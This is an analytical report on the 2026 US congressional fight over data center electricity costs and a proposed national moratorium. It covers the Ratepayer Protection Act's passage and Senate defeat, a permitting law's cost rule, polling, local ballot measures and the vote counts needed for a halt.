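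Supporters often described the bill as if it were binding. Brett Guthrie said it "will ensure that data centers pay their own way," and Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) also uses the word "ensures." In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026*, Castor (2026) told colleagues that electric bills had risen by more than 18 percent on average in a year and a half, and that data centers should pay for the power and upgrades they need. The second point fairly describes the bill's aim but overstates what it would require.

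The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to have modest effects, saying it would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as more states adopt special rates for very large customers (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). While praising the bill, Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chairs the energy subcommittee, said that numerous states, including Ohio, already had such rates. The bill would matter most in states whose commissions had not yet considered the question.

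### From the subcommittee to the House floor

The energy subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on 24 June, the day Frank Pallone endorsed a halt. Google and Microsoft supported the bill, and the Data Center Coalition said it supported the approach, E&E News reported. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch urged members to vote no. The companies were giving up little, since many had already promised the White House they would cover these costs.

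The full committee planned to vote on the bill and eight others on 1 July, but Guthrie called off the meeting the day before, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Republicans' *POSTPONED* (2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *POSTPONED* (2026) attributes the postponement to the House being in recess, so the delay is not much evidence of opposition to the bill. But it left little time for the floor vote Guthrie had wanted before the August recess, because the committee did not meet until 20 July and the House was due to leave at the end of that week.

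By then committee leaders had rewritten the definition of a large customer. The original bill covered any nonresidential site that reached 100 megawatts, which could include steel mills. The new version covered only sites that use their power mainly for data storage and computing. The American Iron and Steel Institute and other industrial groups then dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The change risked losing the support of technology companies, which wanted the same treatment as other large power users, and could invite lawsuits, according to Davidson's *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (2026).

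The committee approved the bill 52 to 0 on 21 July. Several Democrats voted for it while complaining that it was too weak. Pallone called the energy bills "a good start" but said they would not make companies pay in full for the demand they create. Paul Tonko of New York said, "We are not doing what this moment demands of us."

Santaliz (2026) reported in *House votes to curb AI data center costs* that House Republican leaders had not committed to a floor vote. Republicans in close races pushed them to hold one, and many signed on as cosponsors in the weeks before the vote. By 16 September the bill had 35 Republican and seven Democratic cosponsors. Evans and Castor were also in close races.

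The House passed the bill that day by 417 to 3. Leaders used suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and allows no floor amendments. Members therefore could not use an amendment to make the bill stricter or to force a vote on the moratorium.

The three votes against the Ratepayer Protection Act came from progressive Democrats Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois. Only Tlaib was among the moratorium bill's 14 cosponsors on 31 August. The other 13 either voted for the act or did not vote, even though Food & Water Watch, the leading campaigner for a halt, had opposed it. Members could support both measures, since voting for a weak rule now does not stop them from demanding a moratorium later. Pallone called the act "imperfect" and promised that it was "only the beginning."

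Republican leaders presented the bill as a way to keep building data centers. Evans said the country needed them to compete with China but could not make families pay for the growth. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, spoke in favor of both the bill and data centers in one speech.

The Trump administration's support was mostly indirect. The bill would write into law parts of the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement that had more than 300 signers by September, including utilities and electric cooperatives. Portuondo and Davidson (2026) reported in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* that Guthrie promoted the bill behind the scenes as consistent with White House aims. They described no formal endorsement. Two days before the vote, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Still, every Republican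 present voted for the bill, which would have been unlikely if the White House had objected.

### Blocked twice in the Senate

The bill's prospects in the Senate had looked poor since June. Mike Lee of Utah, the Republican chair of the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, said then that he did not have data center legislation "identified as a priority." Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican and former state energy regulator, said Congress was "probably not going to do anything" before the end of the year. He argued FERC had given lawmakers "a little bit of a breather" by ordering regional grid operators to propose changes to how they handle large new customers. But Josh Hawley wanted the Senate to pass the bill and said "there shouldn't be any more data center development until it's done."

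Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, was the bill's main champion in the Senate, where he introduced a companion bill, S. 5028, in mid-July. As lieutenant governor, Husted had helped attract data centers to Ohio. His Democratic opponent in November, former senator Sherrod Brown, was running ads that called him the "face of data centers."

On 17 September, the day after the House vote, Husted asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the energy committee's ranking member, blocked it by objecting. Heinrich said the bill did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy*. He had already called it "basically a voluntary structure." KFYI's *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026) reported that Heinrich proposed a stricter measure, which also met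 opposition.

Majority Leader John Thune tried again on 30 September, holding a recorded vote on whether to take up the bill. The motion got 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names the four Democrats in favor: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Republicans had 53 seats, which implies that Hawley voted in favor and Sanders against. Warnock had called for a statewide moratorium a month earlier, and Ossoff was up for reelection in a state with a lot of data center construction.

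Republicans said Democrats had denied voters relief. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Senate majority whip, wrote that his party "supported ratepayer relief and Senate Democrats stood in the way." Thune accused Democrats of wanting to deny Republicans "another win in an election year."

Democrats said the bill offered no relief to block. Chuck Schumer called it "toothless" in his floor speech that day, and the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They want it optional, which means zero. We want it mandatory." Dick Durbin of Illinois agreed that data centers should pay for grid upgrades but said the bill "does nothing to establish this requirement," according to Boudreaux's *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center energy* (2026).

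The Democrats were mostly right about what the bill would do. If Trump had signed it in October 2026, states would have had until October 2028 to finish considering the standard. The standard would at most keep some new costs off people's bills, though Husted told the Senate that the bill was the only available path to "lower electricity prices." According to Latta, Ohio already had the kind of rate that the bill encouraged.

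The Republicans have a better case on motives. A weak bill does not prevent a stronger one, and nearly every House Democrat had just voted for this one on that basis. Senate Democrats also knew that passing it could help Husted. *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Punchbowl News as saying that they could either look bad for blocking the bill or give Husted a win on the "defining issue" of his race. Democrats denied that this was their reason. Heinrich had introduced his stricter bill over the summer, well before the objection, so their demand for a binding rule was not just an excuse made up to block this bill.

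Thune also had political motives. He scheduled the vote as one of the Senate's last before the campaign, alongside a bill on members' stock trading that included voter identification rules Democrats opposed. The obvious compromise was to make the standard binding through FERC, but there is no report that Republicans offered it.

### The stricter bills

The table compares the Ratepayer Protection Act with three other bills. The thresholds for the two GRID bills come from *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). The GRID Savings Act appears to be the measure Heinrich proposed on 17 September.

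| Bill | Who must do what | Size threshold | How far it got by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) | States must consider making data centers pay for the upgrades they need | 100 megawatts | Passed the House, 417 to 3; blocked twice in the Senate |
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | Data centers must pay the grid costs they cause, under FERC rules | 150 megawatts | Met opposition in the Senate on 17 September |
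| GRID Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | New data centers must bring their own power and stay off the grid | 20 megawatts | Introduced in February; no reported vote |
| No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act (Hawley) | Large technology companies lose special tax breaks for data centers in low-income areas | None reported | Introduced in September; no reported vote |

Heinrich's bill is stricter than the House bill but covers fewer sites. Under the Ratepayer Protection Act, a state would have to consider charging a new 120-megawatt data center the full cost of the upgrades. The GRID Savings Act would not apply to that data center, and the GRID Act would keep it off the grid. Unlike these three bills, the Sanders bill would cover a 12-megawatt building that runs a chatbot for millions of people.

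Heinrich's bill would also give reliable transmission service to companies that pay for grid upgrades, which developers in a hurry might welcome. That makes the bill a plausible compromise between the parties, at least in theory.

The GRID Act would do more to protect ratepayers from the cost of new lines and substations, because a data center that never connects to the grid does not need them. But many developers would probably turn to on-site gas turbines, which would expose people nearby to exhaust and could raise fuel costs for ordinary power plants by increasing demand for gas. A developer who had to wait years for turbines would face something close to a moratorium. Of these cost bills, the GRID Act comes closest to a halt, and it has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor.

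Hawley's tax bill would end a benefit that influences where companies build, but it would not change who pays for new power lines.

None of the stricter bills had advanced far. In late July, Siegel described the Ratepayer Protection Act as "relatively modest" and as the only major bill on data center energy to gain traction in Congress. At that point, it was reasonable to think a modest bill was the most Congress could pass.

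### The cost rule that became law

After the elections, Congress returned to energy permits. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican leading Senate negotiations on permits, had said in June that data centers were not part of the talks. But the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December, requires large data centers to pay the extra costs of serving them.

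That requirement is closer to the "mandatory" rule Schumer demanded in September than to the bill he blocked. Blocking the House bill therefore did not leave ratepayers with nothing, contrary to what Barrasso's complaint implied, although Democrats could not have been sure of that when they voted.

Democrats got the rule in exchange for faster permits, which critics had warned would speed up data center construction. Schumer accepted the deal, but Jeffries opposed it.

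The law also leaves out data centers' effect on wholesale power prices, which could be large. Suppose new data centers raise the price of power across a region by $2 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $20 more a year if its utility passed on the whole increase, and ten million such households would together pay $200 million more.

### What moved Congress

The moratorium's backers can point to how quickly Congress acted once members thought they could lose their seats over data centers. In June, senior Republican senators saw no need to legislate on the issue this year. By September, House Republicans in close races wanted a vote, and Thune was using some of the Senate's last hours before the campaign to hold another.

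But that pressure came mainly from voters and local disputes. No report credits the Sanders bill with moving the Ratepayer Protection Act, though calls for a halt may have helped slightly. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the ratepayer bill came as lawmakers at every level of government were calling for moratoriums, but she expected the direct effect of the bill, which states could reject, to be "more limited."

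BAAJA set a cost rule while companies kept building, so the backers' stronger claim, that Congress will set rules only if construction stops first, is wrong about costs. The claim holds up better for the Sanders bill's other conditions. BAAJA's payment rule partly meets one of the eight conditions, the one on electricity bills. Neither that rule nor the Ratepayer Protection Act requires local consent, protects jobs or makes AI products safer.

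The modest bill failed despite the 417 votes in the House, while a firmer rule passed when it came with permits that Republicans and the industry wanted. How strict a rule can be and still pass seems to depend heavily on what else is in the bill. Such a trade is easier to arrange for power lines than for pollution or AI safety, where companies would have to accept limits on what they do, not just pay more.

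No recorded vote on a standalone binding cost rule has been reported in either chamber, so nobody knows how many Republicans would support one. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that he expected Democrats to push for more federal mandates in the new Congress. They could start with the wholesale prices that BAAJA leaves out. Every Republican who voted in September supported the principle that data centers should pay their own way, which would make a binding version awkward to oppose. In the Senate, however, 41 Republicans could filibuster to prevent a final vote.

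## Whether voters want a halt and whether Congress responds

Anger over data centers helped push Congress toward rules on costs, but people can be angry without wanting all construction to stop. Backers of the moratorium say most Americans want a halt. In August, Sanders wrote on X that people had called him and Ocasio-Cortez "crazy" for proposing one, and added, "Today, 75% of Americans agree." Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says He Was Labeled 'Radical,' 'Crazy' and an Extremist* (2026) shows that the 75% figure came from a different question, which was whether people would oppose a new data center near where they live.

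Backers of the moratorium can point to a poll in which most voters, but fewer than 75 percent, supported a national halt. Support was far lower in a poll that offered strict rules as an alternative.

### Opposition to a site nearby

Sanders cited a survey that Embold Research ran for Heatmap, a news company that covers energy and climate. Embold polled 2,045 registered voters by text message from 8 to 13 August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). More than six in ten were strongly opposed to a data center near their home. When voters were asked the same question a year earlier, 43 percent were in favor and 42 percent against. Opposition reached 51 percent in February and, according to Meyer's *The Backlash to the Boom* (2026), 70 percent in late May.

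Other pollsters found a similar rise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July and found that 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent four months before (*Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026). In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January (POLITICO, *Poll*, 2026). Gallup had already reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data center (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026).

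The level of opposition is less certain than the trend. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found in May that 38 percent of voters would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Embold found about twice as much opposition the same month, a gap far too big to be sampling error. Differences in how pollsters recruit people and what neutral answers they offer may explain some of the gap. Many people are also unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, according to Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people said they knew a lot about them.

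Voters who oppose a data center nearby may accept one in another state, or may not want Congress to decide. On 21–23 June, Rasmussen Reports, a conservative-leaning pollster, asked 1,129 likely voters about local construction and the role of Congress. Its *Questions* (2026) gives the choice as whether Congress should "regulate data center construction at a national level" or leave the matter to state and local governments. Its *Data Centers* reports that most voters opposed a local site but did not want Congress involved. Its *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reports that 57 percent still opposed a local site after the elections.

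### Support for a national halt

The most favorable poll for the moratorium's backers, which Embold ran for Heatmap in May, found majorities for a national halt among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Support in each group was between 55 and 66 percent, so overall support must have been around 60 percent.

Several other pollsters asked related questions. Change Research (2026) and The Inquirer (2026) reported on whether voters wanted the country to build data centers at all. Milltown asked about a moratorium. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) described a Morning Consult question that linked a halt to electricity demand. Morning Consult also ran the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That poll offered voters a choice between a moratorium and rules.

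| Pollster and source | Dates and sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | April; U.S. voters | Building data centers across the United States | 36% support, 53% oppose |
| Milltown Partners, in Axios | 10–20 May; 6,872 registered voters | A moratorium on construction of new data centers | 49% support, 16% oppose, 27% neither, 8% don't know |
| Embold Research, for Heatmap | 15–28 May; 4,118 registered voters | A nationwide halt to new data center construction | Democrats 66% to 19%, independents 58% to 21%, Republicans 55% to 28% |
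| Morning Consult, in Draeger | By mid-June; Americans | Stop building to reduce electricity demand, or keep building and increase supply | 45% stop, 38% continue |
| Morning Consult, for ARI | 17–19 July; 2,202 registered voters | Clear rules "allowing responsible data centers to be built," or a moratorium on all new ones | 57% rules, 23% moratorium, 9% neither, 12% not sure |
| Siena University, with the New York Times and The Inquirer | 17–21 August; 760 likely Pennsylvania voters | Whether the U.S. should construct data centers to house AI | Six in ten against |

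In the ARI poll, fewer than one in four voters chose a moratorium. The wording favored rules, which were described as bringing transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher electric bills. It listed no benefits for a moratorium and didn't mention that it might be temporary. But another question in the same poll, which did not mention a moratorium, gave a similar result. When voters were asked about a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own grid infrastructure and went through a public review, 58 percent said they would let it proceed and 24 percent said they would stop it.

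Comparing the ARI and Heatmap results suggests that more than half of the people who support a halt would settle for strict rules. This estimate is rough because the polls reached different people two months apart, and because the ARI poll had no answer for voters who wanted to halt construction until Congress passed rules.

None of these polls tested the bill itself. The questions did not mention that it would stop half-finished projects, block upgrades or ban most exports of AI hardware, and those details would probably reduce support for it. Its AI safety requirements might restore some of that support. In Oregon, 89 percent of voters wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models, according to OPB (2026).

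Opponents have overstated their evidence too. Third Way, a center-left think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, before the bill existed. Becker and Sagatelova (2026) reported the results in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* and concluded that support for a national moratorium "doesn't extend far beyond the Beltway." But those results covered whether voters thought a ban would lower electricity prices, not whether they wanted one. Forty-eight percent said a temporary ban would lower prices, and 61 percent said making technology companies pay more would. Voters could still want a halt because of noise, water use or fear of AI.

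Support for pauses in single states is at least as strong. *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers* (Friedman, 2026) reports an April poll in New Jersey in which 65 percent favored a moratorium until the state built more power plants. The International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members work on such plants, sponsored the poll. OPB reported 66 percent support for a temporary block in Oregon, with 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans in favor. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found 71 percent support for a temporary ban in Ohio.

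State pauses may be easier to support because voters trust state officials more. Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* (2026) reports a survey of 5,428 people in January and February. It showed respondents randomly paired choices and asked whom they trusted more to protect communities from data centers. People picked their governor in 66 percent of the match-ups and Democrats in Congress in 48 percent. But companies could weaken support for state pauses by committing to pay for electricity and reduce local environmental damage, Chalfant (2026) reported in October in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*.

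### What the local measures did

The elections of 3 November tested opinion in actual votes, but only on local questions. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures for Newsweek, with voters backing some form of restriction in all but one. Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois seven. The measures varied a lot:

- **Outright bans.** Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua in Ohio approved these, and one community each in California and Florida also prohibited data centers.
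- **Size limits.** The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts.
- **Voter approval.** A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million.
- **Land use.** Voters in one Nevada community rejected a proposal to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.
- **Advisory questions.** One New Jersey community and several in Illinois voted against data centers in advisory questions, which do not bind officials. Other Illinois communities backed restrictions or a moratorium on large sites.

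The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments. The requirements would have applied to other industries as well as data centers, so the result does not show that Harwood wanted data centers.

In *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, an article for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) counted 47 measures and called them all moratoriums, though many were not. They gave inconsistent results, reporting that 44 had passed but also that all but one had passed and eight were still undecided. The total may depend partly on which measures are included. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for instance, counts zoning referendums and votes on agreements with developers, as long as the question itself is about data centers.

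Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77 percent of them for restriction. That is a large margin, but it comes from fewer than one in 300 of the more than 100 million Americans who usually vote in midterms. Local measures also tend to appear where residents have already organized against a project.

Even a vote for an outright ban is weak evidence of how voters view the federal bill. A voter in Piqua can vote to keep data centers out of town and still be content to see them built in Columbus. The 25-megawatt limits are also looser than the Sanders bill, which has a power threshold of 20 megawatts. The measures are good evidence that communities want control over construction, but the bill would give them that control only after the national halt ended.

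### Whether data centers cost Republicans their seats

Many Democrats campaigned against data centers in 2026. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Winning candidates in many races pledged to clamp down on data centers, and campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads featuring data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

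Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) went further, claiming that the strongest supporters of data centers in Congress were the most likely to lose their seats. Newsweek scored every member on AI policy from 1, an "AI Skeptic," to 5, an "AI Booster," using their votes and public statements. When it published the analysis on 4 November, 15 House Republicans had lost, and it classed 13 of them, or 87 percent, as boosters.

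A Democratic wave could produce the same result even if no voter cared about data centers. Republicans averaged 3.64 on the data center part of the scorecard and Democrats 1.97. Since Republicans were losing seats to Democrats, most of the candidates who lost were bound to be from the party that favored data centers.

Interpreting this result requires knowing what share of all House Republicans were boosters, which Newsweek did not report. If the share was 80 percent and 15 Republicans lost for reasons unrelated to AI, about 12 of the losers would be boosters on average, and there would be a 40 percent chance of 13 or more. If only half of House Republicans were boosters, that chance would be under 1 percent, and the result would be striking. An average of 3.64 suggests that the share was high.

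Newsweek's Senate figures are also inconsistent. It wrote that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The share reaches 60 percent only if it includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the article singled out for donations from the AI industry, not for a booster score.

Several races also fit poorly with the idea that voters punished members for their records on data centers. Gabe Evans and Jon Husted, both boosters on Newsweek's list, had led the push for the Ratepayer Protection Act. Mike Rogers, a Republican who backed a moratorium, lost a Senate race in Michigan, according to VoteWiser. A fairer test would compare boosters with other Republicans in equally close districts. Democratic primaries could also help separate the effect of the issue from that of party, but Newsweek's analysis covers only the general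 election.

Data centers may still have decided some races. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, which suggests they thought the issue could help them. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran ads attacking "Data Center Darline" and beat Graham, who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district.

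POLITICO's October poll also found that Americans had become more likely to oppose candidates who favored data center construction, a reversal from the start of the year. Such answers are only a rough guide to how people vote. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption," and that tax breaks for data centers combined the two. If he is right, data centers helped Democrats mainly as an example of why life was expensive, and a candidate could use the issue that way without supporting a halt.

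### When a pause reaches a governor

Support for a pause can be hard to turn into law even where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office, as in New York and Maine. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause in the spring of 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, which had no exception for a $550 million project. The drawbacks of a pause are easy to identify when a particular project is waiting, while the benefits are spread across everyone who might have had a data center nearby.

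New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on new permits around the start of June. Heatmap reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had signaled opposition to a broad moratorium, calling it "a local decision for municipalities," but was looking at the idea "intensely." In mid-July she made New York the first state to pause permits. Her pause lasts up to a year and covers sites of 50 megawatts or more, Benzinga reported.

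Heatmap's poll, published before Hochul acted, found that Americans were just as likely to support a pause in their own state as a national one. Public opinion may therefore have influenced her, but it was already moving against data centers when Mills vetoed Maine's bill. The terms of the pause probably mattered too. Like Maine's bill, the Sanders bill makes no exception for projects under way. It also has no end date.

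Other Democratic governors set conditions on data centers. J.B. Pritzker of Illinois paused tax breaks for data centers and asked the legislature for rules on water, energy and nondisclosure agreements, Heatmap reported. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania imposed stricter energy and environmental standards in August. The governors of Virginia and New Jersey also announced tougher rules, according to Edwards. Some local governments went further, including Montgomery County, Maryland, which adopted an 18-month moratorium.

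Republican governors have faced similar opposition. Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe celebrated a $15 billion Google project in New Florence, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Residents in and around the town were already suing the county over an Amazon project across the road. An organizer there told Heatmap that the county has long voted Republican.

### Whether members of Congress moved

If public opinion was driving members toward a halt, endorsements should have followed the polls and elections, and a few did. Frank Pallone endorsed a national moratorium on 24 June, about a month after Heatmap's poll on the question, and the House bill gained its first nine cosponsors the same week. Both events came about three weeks before New York's pause, so the pause could not have prompted them, although members may have expected it.

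Pallone credited opposition from towns in his district. The timing fits that explanation and an effect from national polls equally well. Many of the same complaints about utility bills and pollution were behind both the local opposition and the poll results, so their effects on him would be hard to separate even with a complete record of his conversations.

Events in July fit less well with the idea that Congress responds to voters. New York acted in mid-July and local opposition kept rising nationally, but by 29 July Pallone wanted to try rules first and keep a moratorium in reserve. Chuck Schumer also told union leaders that month that Democrats had not called for a halt. Five more members had joined the House bill by the end of August, but the timing alone cannot show whether they were responding to voters, to New York or to requests from Ocasio-Cortez.

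Cosponsorship did not closely follow where voters organized against data centers. Ohio had more than half of the measures Trapnell counted, but none of the 14 cosponsors on 31 August came from Ohio. Wisconsin, Florida, Nevada and North Dakota also had measures but no cosponsors. The comparison is imperfect because some members from these states were Republicans, who would be unlikely to sign a Sanders bill. Still, it suggests that strong local opposition was not enough to persuade members to cosponsor.

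The clearest movement came after the 3 November elections. Josh Hawley called for a moratorium within about a week, and Chellie Pingree joined two members-elect in urging a national halt on 17 November. Heavy Republican losses are a plausible reason for Hawley's announcement, but he had already said there should be no more data center development until the Senate passed the ratepayer bill. Will Lawrence, one of the members-elect, had campaigned against new AI infrastructure, so the election gave him a vote in the next Congress but did not change his position.

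The House bill reportedly had 20 cosponsors on 5 November, six more than on 2 September. The count does not show whether the six signed before the elections, perhaps to impress voters, or in the two days after, perhaps in response to the results.

Most Democrats in Congress had seen the same polls and won or lost in the same elections, but they did not endorse a halt. By early December, Congress had instead passed the permitting law with its cost rule for large data centers. The law is closer to what most voters chose in ARI's poll than a moratorium would be, but it lacks the community input and much of the protection on electric bills that the poll described.

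## Whether a national halt could pass

From January, Democrats will have enough seats to pass a halt in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they will be four votes short of ending a filibuster, and they will have too few votes in either chamber to override a veto. These counts assume that every Democrat would vote yes, but many clearly would not. A national halt is therefore very unlikely to become law before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, although narrower measures have a better chance.

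### The vote count

By 4 December, Democrats had won 260 House seats, at least 87 more than Republicans, with two races still uncalled, according to Lee (2026) in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Their Senate caucus will have 56 members, including two independents, Sanders and Angus King of Maine, by the Associated Press count in Hanson (2026), *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*.

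The table assumes that every seat is filled and every member votes. Formal supporters are the sponsor and the cosponsors.

| Step | Votes needed | Formal supporters, early November 2026 | Democratic caucus, January 2027 | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 21 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 1 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 1 | 56 | 0 |
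| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 21 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 1 | 56 | 11 |

The figure of 21 is based on the less certain count of 20 House cosponsors on 5 November. The last complete list, still current on 2 September, has 15 supporters, including Ocasio-Cortez. By either count, the bill had less than a tenth of the votes it needed to pass the House.

House Democrats could lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republican support. The party won 215 seats in 2024 and has gained a net 45 since then. If 45 Democrats voted no, the bill would fall three votes short. The Congressional Progressive Caucus had nearly 100 members in 2026, so even if all of them voted yes, they would supply less than half the votes needed. Backers would have to win over most of the party's moderates, probably including some who had just taken seats from Republicans.

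The large majority also weakens the backers' bargaining position. Michele Swers, a Georgetown political scientist, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. If the party had only 220 seats, the bill's 21 supporters could have threatened to vote down the leaders' other bills until the moratorium got a vote, but with 260 seats, Hakeem Jeffries can pass those bills without them.

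In the Senate, Mark Warner and John Fetterman have rejected a halt. Without them, the caucus would have 54 votes and need six Republicans to end a filibuster, or 13 to override a veto. Josh Hawley is the only Republican senator who has called for a national halt, and his terms are much narrower than Sanders's.

### What cosponsor counts miss

Many members vote for bills they never cosponsored. The Ratepayer Protection Act had 42 cosponsors on the day the House passed it with 417 votes, or roughly ten votes per cosponsor. That ratio should not be applied to the moratorium, where it would predict about 200 votes. Leaders of both parties let their members support the ratepayer bill, and large technology companies could accept it. Undecided members have much less reason to vote for the moratorium, which the party's leaders avoid and the industry fights.

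The count does not include Frank Pallone, who had not signed the bill by 2 September, and perhaps Chellie Pingree. Some members also wait until a vote is scheduled to take a position, because signing can lose them support at home and gain them nothing if the bill does not advance.

The count can also overstate support. A member in a safe seat risks little by signing on to a bill that has no chance of passing, but might hesitate if a yes vote would stop a half-built project in the district and send its construction workers home.

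At least two of the cosponsors on the August list, Bonnie Watson Coleman and Jesús García, did not run for reelection and will not be in the next Congress. Adam Hamawy, one of the two members-elect who called for a halt in November, will take Watson Coleman's seat, so his election does not increase the number of supporters. After these changes, the House members publicly committed to some kind of national halt probably number in the twenties. A few other progressives have praised the idea without signing on.

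### The filibuster and the veto

Senate Democrats could change the 60-vote requirement through the nuclear option, in which 51 senators set a new precedent for how the chamber applies its rules. Vice President JD Vance would break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans, so Democrats could lose at most five votes from their caucus. At least four members of the caucus, Fetterman, Warner, King and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Abolition would therefore need the votes of almost every other member, including new senators from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas.

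On 1 December, Democrats also rejected Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to end the rule and had challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership partly on that issue. Schumer has refused to commit either way since the elections, Mesa reported in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Sanders, who had backed Van Hollen, has good reason to want the rule changed, since his bill is among those it would block.

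Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed a smaller change. Their package would keep the 60-vote threshold for most bills but let bipartisan ones pass with a simple majority. In theory, a moratorium with Hawley's support might qualify, depending on how much support from the other party the rule required. But the package itself needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want it adopted before Daines retires in January.

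Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with 51 votes. A construction ban would almost certainly not qualify, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental to their purpose. A tax on new data centers might qualify, and so might ending their tax breaks. A high enough tax would stop many companies from building, but the richest could pay it and continue.

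The president can veto a bill passed by any of these routes, including reconciliation. Trump wants construction to speed up and has urged the country to "Let Data Reign," so he would almost certainly veto the Sanders bill. He has been more flexible about costs. He signed the permitting law with its cost rule, and Newsweek reported that he had also been willing to sign the Ratepayer Protection Act. Democrats can therefore expect to get further with him on electricity costs than on a halt.

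### What could still happen before 3 January

The 119th Congress had four weeks left on 6 December. A committee could still take up either bill, but until the new Congress begins, Brett Guthrie chairs House Energy and Commerce and Ted Cruz chairs Senate Commerce. Both oppose the bills and have no reason to bring them up in their last weeks as chairs.

House members can bypass a committee with a discharge petition, which any member can start once a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days. If 218 members sign, any signer can call for a vote after seven more legislative days, and the Speaker must schedule it promptly. Democrats hold fewer than 218 seats, so they would need a few Republicans to sign even if every Democrat did. The moratorium's supporters would have to collect almost 200 more signatures over the holidays, and newly elected members cannot sign until they take office.

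A petition can succeed when a bill already has nearly enough votes. In November 2025, all the House Democrats and four Republicans signed one to force a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Days later, after Trump dropped his opposition, the House passed the bill 427 to 1. Here too, far more members voted for the bill than had signed the petition. But nearly all House Democrats supported that petition from the start, while only about a tenth of them support the moratorium.

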